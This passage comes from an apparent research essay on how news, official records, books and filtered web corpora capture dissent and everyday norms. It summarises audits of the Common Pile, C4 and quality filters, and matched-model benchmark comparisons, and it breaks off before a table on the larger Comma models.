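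The best evidence comes from 1986, when the House of Representatives stopped resisting after a White House campaign that portrayed opponents as soft on communism. Congressional opposition fell from 19% to 5% of all opinions in the news. Opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although several regular columnists still opposed the war. Across the 17 periods Bennett compared, the correlation between official opposition and opposition on the opinion pages was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure.

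Bennett warned that 17 periods are too few to put much weight on the statistics, and that one case study is not enough to support a general theory. Another weakness is that Bennett measured opposition in Congress by how much of it the *Times* reported, so the correlation is between two parts of the same newspaper. If editors lost interest in critics of the policy, both figures would fall. The hypothesis is also vague about whether newspapers give each official view space in proportion to its support or only stay within the limits of official debate. *Unamerican Views* (2017) argues that the model does not transfer well outside the United States.

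Even if Bennett was right, indexing probably affects a training corpus less than it affected someone reading the newspaper in the summer of 1986. A corpus pools many years, so it still includes the objections of 1983 to 1985. Indexing would distort the corpus more on questions where officials never disagreed. If every councillor always supported the eleven o'clock noise limit, the local newspaper might have very little on why some residents hate it.

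### How newspapers write about protest

Bennett expected people outside official debate to appear in the news mainly when they protested or broke the law, and in an unflattering context. Other researchers call a similar pattern the *protest paradigm*, in which reporters focus more on what protesters do than on what they want. According to Scientific American's *Here's Why the News Didn't Tell You What Protesters Really Wanted*, 15 of the 27 paragraphs in one Associated Press report on the 2024 protests at Columbia University contained things like arrests, clashes and nuisance, and one mentioned the protesters' issues.

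In *Troublemakers in the Streets?*, Gruber (2021) examined 27,496 articles about domestic protest in eight national British newspapers from 1992 to 2017. Gruber first coded 500 articles by hand for features such as the main topic, the main actor and whom the article blamed. Factor analysis of these codes produced seven *frames*, or recurring ways of presenting a protest, and Gruber then used a machine-learning classifier to identify each frame in the remaining articles. About 60% of articles contained at least one frame that undermines protesters, such as presenting them as violent or as a nuisance. About 39% contained a frame that supports them, and an article could contain both. The frame that explains the protesters' cause and grievances rose from 20.2% of articles in 1992 to 45.1% in 2016, while the undermining frames showed no clear trend.

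The classifier for that frame was the weakest of the seven. It agreed with the original coding on three quarters of the test articles, and about a quarter of the articles it put in the category did not belong there. The true share may be lower than 45%, but the error would have to grow over the years to explain the increase. *Measuring the Protest Paradigm* gives another reason for caution. It compared two automated methods on news agency reports from Latin America and southern Europe. The methods agreed well about frames such as violence but poorly about whether reports presented protesters as troublemakers or as people in a righteous struggle.

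An unflattering frame is also sometimes accurate. Gruber found that violent protests got more negative coverage. Coverage also seems to depend on what a protest is about. In *Protests, Media Coverage, and a Hierarchy of Social Struggle* (2019), Kilgo and Harlow compared coverage in 16 American newspapers and found that it delegitimized protests about anti-Black racism and Indigenous rights more than protests about other issues.

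Coverage also varied by country in *Student protests against Israeli action in Gaza* (Brooks, 2026), an analysis of 90 newspaper articles about the 2024 protests in France, Ireland, Spain and the United Kingdom. The 33 Irish and Spanish articles contained almost no criticism of the students, and many celebrated them. British coverage was mostly critical, largely because right-leaning newspapers published about three quarters of the articles. Brooks connects the differences partly to government policy, since Ireland and Spain recognized Palestine as a state in May 2024 and the other two governments did not. This looks like indexing, but public opinion in Ireland and Spain also favoured recognition, so the comparison can't separate the influence of officials from that of readers. The Spanish articles came from only two newspapers.

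Newspapers can cover protesters unfavorably and still print their reasons for protesting. The best evidence for this is *Tracing Protest Motives* (Ketelaars, 2017), which draws on surveys of people at 14 demonstrations against government cuts in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In their own words, 2,496 of them explained why they had come, who was to blame and what should happen instead. Ketelaars sorted the answers into 627 distinct reasons and looked for each one in the organizers' official platform and in 100 newspaper articles from the four months before each demonstration.

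| Where the reason also appeared | Share of the 627 distinct reasons | Share of all 9,214 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and platform | 35% | 58% |
| Newspapers only | 47% | 34% |
| Platform only | 2% | 1% |
| Neither | 16% | 7% |

More than 80% of the distinct reasons thus appeared in the newspapers, including many that the organizers had left out. This seriously challenges the view that edited text lacks people's reasons for dissenting. The test was generous, though, because a reason counted if it appeared in just one of the hundred articles, and coders matched meanings even where the wording was very different. Austerity was also a major political issue and got far more coverage than a street's quarrel over noise would.

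The matched passages also differ in personal detail. At a British demonstration, one person wrote, "I'm worried my husband could lose his job with these university budget cuts." The matching newspaper passage said that cuts to welfare and higher education funding do not add up to job creation. The argument is roughly the same, but only the demonstrator mentions a husband. Ketelaars also excluded the 6% of stated motives that had nothing to do with the issue, such as coming because one's wife asked. That was sensible for a study of political motives, but those answers contain everyday norms about what spouses do for each other.

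### What people say when the powerful are not listening

Some dissent never becomes a protest. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott argued that people with little power often show agreement in front of those who have it and speak differently among themselves. He called the open dealings between the two groups the *public transcript*, and what either group says out of the other's hearing a *hidden transcript*. Landlords, for example, also talk differently when no tenants are present. Rumours, jokes and folk tales fall between the two transcripts, because people can use them to voice disguised dissent in public and deny it if challenged.

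In a Malaysian rice-growing village, Scott found that farmers who resented an official religious tithe handed over much less grain than they owed but did not protest against it. An archive would contain the rule and the low receipts, but no text in which a farmer objects.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, described the same thing in his 1845 memoir. An enslaved man met the owner of his plantation on the road, did not recognize him, and answered honestly when the owner asked how his master treated him. A few weeks later the owner had him sold. Douglass wrote that enslaved people therefore almost always told strangers they were content. Even a carefully transcribed collection of these answers would have given a false account of how they felt.

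Scott's theory is hard to test, because an observer who sees only compliance can always suppose that the dissent is hidden, even though some of the compliance may be sincere. The anthropologist Susan Gal (1995), in *Language and the "Arts of Resistance"*, also criticized the assumption that offstage talk is the authentic kind. People perform for their friends too, and a tenant who curses the landlord in the pub may be exaggerating.

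The open web is only a partial remedy. Pseudonyms let people write things that they would not tell an employer or a landlord, but most private talk is missing from web-scale corpora too. Some hidden transcripts do enter permitted text, such as Douglass's memoir, which is in the public domain, but usually after the danger to the writer has passed.

### Dissent in official forms

Institutions also deliberately preserve much dissent. In many countries, judges who disagree with a ruling publish their reasons alongside it. When the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote a dissent that is now much more admired than the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union, however, publishes a single judgment in each case, with no dissents, so a model trained only on its rulings might wrongly learn that its judges never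 disagree.

Parliamentary records contain opposition speeches in full, with reasons and replies, and these are often better argued than forum threads. But few people in parliament speak for a view that no party holds, which is the limit Bennett described.

Public comments and petitions add the views of people who hold no office to the institutional record. American agencies generally have to invite comments before they adopt a rule, and the comments can be as blunt as anything online. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, but New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fabricated. A developer could find real objections in such a file but should not use it to estimate how many people held them. Petitions can show the scale of dissent, which a forum thread rarely does. In 2019,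 more than six million people signed a petition on the UK Parliament's website to cancel Brexit. They all signed the same few sentences, so the petition doesn't record each person's reasons.

Court testimony probably comes closest to everyday speech. The *Proceedings of the Old Bailey* reported nearly 200,000 trials at London's main criminal court between 1674 and 1913, and many of the reports include witnesses' words as shorthand writers took them down. Servants, lodgers and shopkeepers explained who had a key, when the household went to bed and what they thought when a stranger offered them cheap silver spoons. Witnesses often had to describe what was usual to show that something was wrong, so the reports contain a lot about ordinary habits, though only those relevant to a crime, mostly theft.

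### Novels, memoirs and advice books

Publishers' books contain much of the everyday morality that official records lack. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Collins decides to introduce himself to Mr Darcy at a ball, and Elizabeth Bennet tries to stop him because Darcy is his social superior and should speak first. In about a page, the scene shows the norm, the reason for it, a man ignoring it and Elizabeth's embarrassment as she watches. Novelists can also report what a character thinks but is too polite or too frightened to say, which court reporters cannot do. Plays lack a narrator but consist almost entirely of dialogue.

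Fiction is better evidence of what people find shameful or admirable than of how often they do those things, because plots are built around trouble. Even the attitudes it shows are those of the sort of people who got published. Memoirs describe real events, but memoirists choose which ones to include and have reputations to protect.

Historians are wary of advice books as a source, even though the books state norms outright. In *Advice to Historians on Advice to Mothers* (1975), Jay Mechling argued that child-rearing manuals are evidence about the people who write them, and that nobody should assume parents followed the advice. The sociologist Norbert Elias noticed in *The Civilizing Process* (1939) that older manners books warn adults against habits, such as blowing one's nose on one's sleeve, that later ones do not mention. Later readers no longer needed the warning. A norm can therefore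 vanish from advice books because it has become universal, as one would expect from reporting bias. Newspaper advice columns are less prone to this because readers send in the problems, although an editor picks which letters to print.

### What editing removes

Editors can change how people sound even when they keep the facts. Hansard's reporters leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes. In *The Hansard Hazard* (2007), Sandra Mollin compared Hansard's text with recordings of the debates and found that the reporters also tended to replace informal wording with more formal and conservative choices. These edits hardly affect what a member of Parliament argued, but they make the text a worse source for a model meant to learn how people sound when they hesitate, back down or lose their temper.

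Other editors remove content. The publishers of the *Old Bailey Proceedings* often shortened the case for the defence, and later left out testimony about sexual offences as unfit to print. In a modern newsroom, a lawyer may ask whether the paper could prove in court that a landlord is a crook. If it could not, the paper rewords the accusation as an allegation or cuts it. This protects people from false charges, and what remains is better evidence about what the landlord did. But blame is one of the main ways people express norms, and legal review is most likely to remove blame that is fierce and aimed at a particular person.

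House style makes many writers sound alike. The Associated Press tells its journalists to avoid obscenities unless there is a compelling reason to quote them, so a journalist may write only that a furious tenant "criticized the decision". Style rules can also help protesters. In 2020 the agency advised care with the word "riot", saying that a focus on property damage had stigmatized people with real grievances. One decision by a few editors affects the wording of thousands of articles, and a model could easily learn that shared wording as if it reflected a broad social consensus.

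### One dispute in several kinds of text

In May 2024, students at Trinity College Dublin camped on the campus and blocked access to the Book of Kells, a medieval manuscript that draws many paying tourists. They wanted the university to end its investments in Israeli companies. The university had recently billed the students' union more than €214,000 for income lost to earlier protests. After five days, it reached an agreement with the protesters. Brooks quotes the university's statements, newspaper reports and commentary, and a student. These quotations show how differently each kind of text treats the same events.

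| Text | Norms it contains | Reasons it gives |
|---|---|---|
| University's bill and statements | Those who disrupt the college should pay for it; disputes should end in talks | Lost income; shared horror at events in Gaza |
| News report, *Irish Examiner* | Talks are the proper way to end a protest (implied) | The university's, in a quotation |
| Comment, *Irish Independent* | Protest should be peaceful and should not endanger treasures | Tourists' disappointment is trivial beside the war |
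| Student, in *The Irish Times* | A students' union should reflect its members' opinion; nearly everyone she knows is neutral or pro-Palestinian | Nobody she has met thinks ties with Israel are a good thing |

The official texts cover more than one might expect, including the formal duty to pay, sympathy for the protesters' motive and even thanks to the students for their engagement. Newspaper comment adds a moral comparison that a university would probably not put in a statement. Only the student describes what other students think, though her estimate is based on her own acquaintances and may be badly wrong.

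Her words are also in an institutional text. A reporter chose to interview her, and an editor chose those sentences, so a developer with a licence for *The Irish Times* could train on them. The reporter would have had much more trouble finding a student who thought the blockade was a mistake but did not want to argue with friends in the camp. That student might have posted under a pseudonym that night, or told only one flatmate.

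## Audits of licensed, filtered and web-scale corpora

A pseudonymous post like that student's reaches a model only if the developer collects its source and the developer's filters keep it. Audits examine both steps. Some count what a corpus contains, while others run a filter over text whose authors are partly known to see whose writing it removes.

### What the Common Pile contains

Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile, the largest corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text they know of, from 30 sources totaling about 7.6 terabytes before cleaning. More than 60% of that is code. The rest includes 20 million patent documents, nearly seven million court cases, books published before 1929 and research papers, but also StackExchange questions and answers, two decades of Ubuntu chat logs and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

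The table sorts the sources into institutional and other text. Its last column gives each group's share of the trillion tokens on which Kandpal and colleagues trained a model called Comma.

| Kind of text | Institutional? | Raw size (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Yes | 1,003 | 661 | 4% |
| Research papers and abstracts | Yes | 371 | 351 | 34% |
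| Books | Yes | 256 | 149 | 4% |
| Law, government and parliament | Yes | 169 | 128 | 4% |
| Teaching materials and news | Yes | 7 | 5 | 1% |
| Code | No | 4,775 | 260 | 13% |
| Wikis | No | 528 | 71 | 10% |
| Openly licensed web pages | Mixed | 260 | 58 | 9% |
| Forums and chat | No | 165 | 135 | 20% |
| YouTube transcripts | No | 22 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Task datasets and recipes | No | 7 | 3 | 0.5% |

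Some of these labels are debatable. Patents count as institutional because applicants write them to a patent office's format and the office publishes them. Wikis have rules too, but they don't count because volunteers write the pages and no editor has to approve them first. The web pages come from 537 sites of many kinds, and counting all of them as institutional would make little difference.

A developer who kept only the institutional sources would have about 1.3 terabytes, or 70% of the filtered text. Just over half of that text would be patents. Kandpal and colleagues expected patents to make poor training text because of their odd wording and repetition, so they used only a quarter of them. They repeated most of the research papers six times. With those weights, research papers would make up about 72% of an institutional-only training mix and news less than 0.1%.

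Rulings, debates, newspapers and novels, from which a model could learn the most about norms, make up a minority of the institutional text in an open corpus. All of these except news are still large in absolute terms, with about 19 billion tokens of court cases and 5 billion of Project Gutenberg books. The corpus seems to lack one useful source of dissent, the public comments on Regulations.gov, the American government's site for proposed rules. The site also holds agencies' own documents, and Kandpal and colleagues describe taking only those.

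Dropping everything non-institutional from the Common Pile would remove the forums, chat logs and transcribed speech, which together supply about a fifth of the training tokens. Much of this is technical, such as bug reports on GitHub and people helping each other install Ubuntu. StackExchange is broader and includes sites on parenting, the workplace and getting on with other people. The YouTube transcripts contain nearly five billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much as the recorded everyday conversation in the British National Corpus. But they come from about 2,000 hand-picked channels of lectures, tutorials, reviews and vlogs, so most of them probably have one person addressing an audience. Kandpal and colleagues note that personal blogs, hobbies and sport are poorly represented. The full Common Pile therefore already contains little everyday conversation about the people one knows,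 and comparing it with its institutional part would mostly test the effect of losing technical talk.

### Whose writing a quality filter keeps

Web-scale corpora lose text as well, because developers run quality filters over the raw crawl. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, measured whose writing one such filter would keep. They rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, from its published description. It gives each document $d$ a score between 0 and 1,

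$$P(\text{high quality} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b + \sum_i w_i x_i(d)\right)}},$$

where each $x_i(d)$ records how a word or short phrase occurs in the document. Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ so that scores are high for a reference set and low for random pages from the crawl. The reference set consisted of Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Nothing in the formula concerns whether a text is true or useful. A document scores well if its wording resembles the reference set.

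Gururangan and colleagues tested the filter on American high-school newspapers because they needed many texts of one broad kind by writers from different backgrounds. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019, and matched each school to official statistics about the school and its area.

They first looked at what raised or lowered the scores of 10,000 opinion pieces. Topic had the largest effect. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sports teams scored 25 points higher. Pieces about Christmas, clothes and holidays scored 6 points lower than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. These are regression estimates, so each holds the other factors constant. By these estimates, an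 800-word column on the election without those pronouns would score about 58 points higher than a 200-word column on food that uses "I".

The pronoun penalty is small compared with the effects of topic and length, but all three count against short first-person remarks about everyday matters, which are a main source of information about descriptive norms.

A second regression compared the average scores of 968 schools. Scores were higher at larger schools and in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest, with average scores about one point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 percentage points higher. The effects add up to a large difference between a rich city suburb and a poor rural district, but all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

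Gururangan and colleagues could not tell who wrote any of the articles. Their wealth and education figures describe ZIP codes, and the students on a newspaper may be richer or poorer than their neighbours. The schools all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample. The results may also not carry over to social media. GPT-3 may still have trained on low-scoring text, because its developers sampled documents according to their scores instead of discarding everything below a cutoff.

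The scores agreed poorly with other measures of quality. News sites with good and bad records on factual accuracy scored about the same. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, while essays on whether to travel in a group, which often drew on personal experience, scored near the bottom. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

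### Individuals, organisations and newer filters

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the ten common filters they tested removed organisations' pages more often than individuals'. The results above might suggest the opposite, and Lucy and colleagues had expected something similar. They took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used these pages to work out whether an individual or an organisation ran each site, what it was about and, for individuals, how they described themselves. They then applied the filters to another page from each site. Some filters were classifiers like GPT-3's, others were language detectors, and one was a set of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols that Google DeepMind devised for its Gopher model. These rules removed 28.3% of the organisations' pages and 25.9% of the individuals'. Nearly all the filters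 still removed organisations' pages more often when Lucy and colleagues compared sites on the same topic.

Many of these organisations were shops and other businesses, whose pages tend to be short, repetitive and full of product names. Most were not the kind of institution whose text fills a licensed corpus. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia kept 26% of pages from sites about research and universities, more than twice the overall rate.

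How much personal writing was kept depended on the filter. The Gopher rules removed fewer pages from personal blogs than from almost any other kind of site, but three classifiers trained on web pages linked on Reddit or Wikipedia gave blogs low scores. Discarding the tenth of all pages that the Wikipedia classifier scored lowest removed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". Such pages are a likely place to find informal norms, such as what parents on the same street tolerate from each other's children.

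Many newer filters use a language model to define quality. For FineWeb-Edu, a selection from the FineWeb corpus, developers had a Llama 3 model grade pages for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the grades. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes the training of a small language model, FineWeb-Edu prioritizes educational material, while DCLM, another filtered corpus, contains more varied and conversational styles. The SmolLM2 developers mixed the two. A filter can therefore favor conversational text or select against it, depending on what its developers counted as good text.

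Newer audits focus mainly on particular groups and on harm. *Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluates how 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, affect African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Like earlier audits, it finds that filtering reduced this variety's share of one well-known web corpus. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) shows that quality filters leave most toxic text in place, so developers cannot rely on them for safety. Filters meant to remove harmful text also lose mentions of named entities, such as people and places. In the same study, filters that compare whole documents removed between 11% and 45% of all such mentions, while the stricter of two lists of banned words removed at most 4.2%.

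### What a list of banned words removed

Lists of banned words can still do a lot of damage to a corpus, as they did to C4. C4 is a cleaned version of a web crawl from April 2019, which Google used to train several models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" and otherwise bad words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version rebuilt without this step. The list had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because long pages are more likely to contain a banned word.

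Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic. Only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics, including legislative debates on same-sex marriage. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or religion. The researchers also read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages.

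They also used a statistical model to guess each page's dialect. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough. By the same labels, African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus. Without the list it would have been about 0.1%, so the list worsened an existing scarcity but was not its main cause.

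A web-scale corpus can also contain a lot of official text. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site, and American government sites contributed a significant amount of text. Researchers who compare a licensed corpus with a web corpus are therefore comparing mixtures that overlap.

### Harmful content in public-domain text

Text in a licensed corpus can be harmful even though an editor or librarian has usually handled it, and old books and newspapers are clear examples. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) examined Common Corpus, a multilingual public-domain collection with many texts from the 18th and 19th centuries. They had a Llama 3.1 model rate two million passages from 0 to 3 on racial, gender, religious and disability bias, and on violence. Most passages scored zero on all five. For each of the four kinds of bias, generally fewer than 5%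 scored above zero. Violence was the most common problem, but the model was very sensitive to any description of violent events. Depending on the dataset, 0% to 3% of passages received the top score, which is for text that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.

The accuracy of these rates depends on the model's judgement, which Arnett and colleagues checked against a very small set of human ratings. The difference between the harmful passages and online abuse matters for learning norms, because a newspaper that called for expelling a minority did so in educated prose, with a publisher's approval, and may have expressed the majority view of its town.

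Filters built for the web handle old text badly. Arnett and colleagues tried one that tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to ordinary words such as "army". Word lists had similar trouble with words like "bitch", which in one set of old newspapers always referred to a female dog or other animal. The Common Pile may have the same weakness, because Kandpal and colleagues screened its court cases and many of its old books with classifiers trained on modern online comments.

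Arnett and colleagues did not want to delete everything that scored badly, because public-domain text is scarce and its historical character is part of its value. They trained a small, fast classifier called Celadon on the Llama ratings and proposed three treatments based on a passage's total score across the five categories:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single category at 3 | Keep the passage as it is |
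| 4 to 6, or a single 3 and nothing else | Keep it and add a generated warning that explains the problem |
| 7 or more | Have a language model rewrite it without the toxic content |

From a racist editorial with a warning attached, a model could learn both what people once printed and that people now disapprove of it. If the editorial is rewritten and nothing marks the change, the model might instead learn that newspapers of 1890 were more tolerant than they were. Arnett and colleagues did not test either effect.

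### Opt-outs and the text that remains

Website owners are also changing what crawlers can collect. A site can publish a *robots.txt* file asking named crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, reports that restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly after 2023. In a year, they went from covering almost no tokens in audited training corpora to covering more than 5% of them, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

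Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites in September 2025. About 11% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, but the rate was 25% among the top thousand and only 4% among shopping sites. It varied even more among 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had assessed:

| Type of news outlet | Share blocking OpenAI's training crawler |
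|---|---|
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from hyperpartisan content rose by a relative 29% on the right and 19% on the left. Blocking of crawlers is a plausible cause, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared only two releases, and the web itself changed in those five years. They found no fall in educational quality, and the proportion of FineWeb good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

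The latest figures, for ordinary websites, are much lower. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports an October 2026 crawl of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites listed by Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages. Only 1.3% opted out of AI training, with national rates from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These lists leave out sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. In Slovakia, where Lawenda could check them against a random sample of all registered domains, they missed about a third of the opt-outs. The opt-out rate in that sample was 4.3%.

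Defaults set by web platforms and hosting companies, rather than decisions by the people who wrote the text, accounted for 78% of these opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one. One of these companies is Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Losing shops' product pages would hardly affect what a model learns about norms. Losing careful news reporting could matter more. Lawenda cites another study in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

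Opt-outs seem to be pulling licensed and crawled corpora further apart. Several newspapers that block most AI crawlers, including *The Times* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's under licensing deals. Developers who pay get the edited news, while those who rely on the open web get less of it and relatively more partisan commentary. Some developers remove more than the opt-out protocol requires. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, the developers removed a site's pages from all earlier crawls if the site had since blocked any of several AI crawlers. They lost more text in English than in other languages as a result.

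### From the contents of a corpus to the behaviour of a model

An audit can show that a corpus has few first-person accounts of late parties, but not whether a model trained on it misjudges late parties. This is partly because developers reweight their sources. Patents are 36% of the filtered Common Pile but only 4% of what Comma trained on, so an audit of the files alone would badly overstate their influence. A token count also does not show how much text a model needs to learn a given norm.

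Dodge and colleagues came closest to connecting a corpus's text to a model's answers. They gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model pretrained on C4. Each question named two people from different ethnic groups and asked, for example, which was a bad driver, without giving any information that could settle it. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". C4 had a matching pattern. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

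The match is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues said they had not shown a causal link. UnifiedQA had also been trained on question-answering data, which could have produced or strengthened the bias. The gap in wording was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. Both are professional news organisations, so which publishers a developer licenses could affect a model's associations even if every text in the corpus is institutional. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the different texts and compare their answers.

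## Training experiments on register and everyday knowledge

Researchers have trained many sets of models that differ only in their training corpus, mostly to find out which corpus produces the best test scores. These *matched models* have the same design, number of parameters and training budget, so a large difference in their scores should come from the text. A small difference may be due to chance, because training is partly random and few researchers can afford to train every model several times.

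A matched comparison also cannot show which property of the text caused the difference in results, because two corpora usually differ in many ways. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes the openly licensed collection of that name, reports that less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's top 1,000 websites also appear in the collection. If a model trained on FineWeb does better than one trained on Common Corpus, the reason could be register, subject matter, the age of the texts or scanning errors in old books.

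### What the benchmarks ask

Most of these studies use the same few *benchmarks*, which are sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers:

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Which ending best completes a short passage, often about an everyday activity | 25% |
| PIQA | Practical tasks with physical objects | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | General knowledge of the everyday world | 20% |
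| SocialIQA | People's motives, feelings and likely next actions | 33% |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects, such as anatomy and US politics | 25% |
| ARC | School science exams | 25% |

A base model may not answer a question at all, so researchers do not ask it to pick a letter. They give it the question $q$, measure how probable it makes each possible answer $a$ as a continuation, and count the most probable answer as its choice. A common score for an answer of $n$ tokens is

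$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Dividing by $n$ keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they are short. A correct choice is evidence that the model *knows* a fact in the thin sense, but not that an assistant built on the model would state that fact or act on it.

SocialIQA comes closest to the subject of norms. In one question, Alex has spilled freshly made food on the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will now want to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. In another, Kai fetches tools for Carson, who could not get them himself, and the model must choose whether Carson will feel inconvenienced, grateful or angry.

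Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built *Social IQA*, a set of about 38,000 such questions, from ATOMIC, a database of 24,000 short events with their likely causes and effects. They paid online workers to turn the events into small scenes and write questions and answers. Many of the wrong answers are right answers to another question about the same scene. For example, getting ready to eat is something Alex did before the spill. People answer 84% to 87% of the questions correctly.

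Sap and colleagues expected language models to find this hard partly because of reporting bias, since people seldom write about everyday acts such as mopping the floor. But a SocialIQA score depends on more than social knowledge. BERT-large, a language model from 2018, reached 64.5% after training on 33,000 of the questions. It still got 45.5% right when the researchers hid both the scene and the question, so it could pick some of the correct answers from their wording alone. The base models below had no such training and score much lower, although most are many times larger than BERT-large.

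### Openly licensed text against the web

Kandpal and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison for licensed text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each. One model used the Comma mixture, their filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile. Three others used older openly licensed collections: KL3M (almost entirely government documents), Common Corpus and the Open License Corpus. The remaining text was unlicensed. The Pile combines 22 varied sources, OSCAR is web text with little filtering, and FineWeb is web text with a lot of it. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

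| Training text | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 38.0 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.7 |
| Comma | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
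| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 40.3 |

Comma beat the other three openly licensed corpora on every benchmark. It also had the best MMLU score and tied with FineWeb on ARC, which Kandpal and colleagues attribute to its large share of scientific text. The MMLU lead is only 0.4 points on a test where all seven models score within five points of guessing, so I would not conclude much from it.

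The deficits on everyday knowledge are much larger. Comma trailed FineWeb by 8.3 points on HellaSwag, 7.6 on PIQA and 4.0 on CommonsenseQA. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile lacks relevant text, and point to evidence that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on blogs, tutorials and hobby pages, which the Common Pile has little of. Adding informal text in general might not help, since the Open License Corpus includes Hacker News comments and still did far worse than Comma.

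Of the seven corpora, KL3M is the closest to purely official text. The model trained on it scored 4.9 points above guessing on HellaSwag, compared with 23.2 for the model trained on FineWeb. On SocialIQA the margins were 4.7 and 7.0. The gap is probably smaller on SocialIQA because models of this size learn little of what it tests, whatever they train on, and not because government documents teach much about other people. All seven SocialIQA scores lie between 37.7 and 40.3. Even if the test used the full development set of 1,954 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so most of these differences could be chance.

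In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of which training text raises HellaSwag scores. They sorted web pages by topic and format, trained 512 very small models on different mixtures, and used the results to predict the best mixture for a given benchmark. The mixture for HellaSwag had a much larger share of tutorials than the web at large, and more pages about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty. The mixture for MMLU favoured science, history and health, along with academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The measured quality of a corpus can therefore depend on the benchmark used.

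They then trained models with a billion parameters on a mixture chosen to suit both benchmarks. The average over nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 54.6%, but SocialIQA fell from 49.9% to 49.3%. Selecting pages for educational value with the FineWeb-Edu filter raised MMLU by four points and lowered SocialIQA by two. Two points is a small difference on this test, but these results give no reason to expect that a corpus chosen for academic knowledge will also be good for social knowledge.

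### The larger Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two Comma models with seven billion parameters, on one and two trillion tokens. They compared these with existing models of about the same size and training budget, all trained on unlicensed text:

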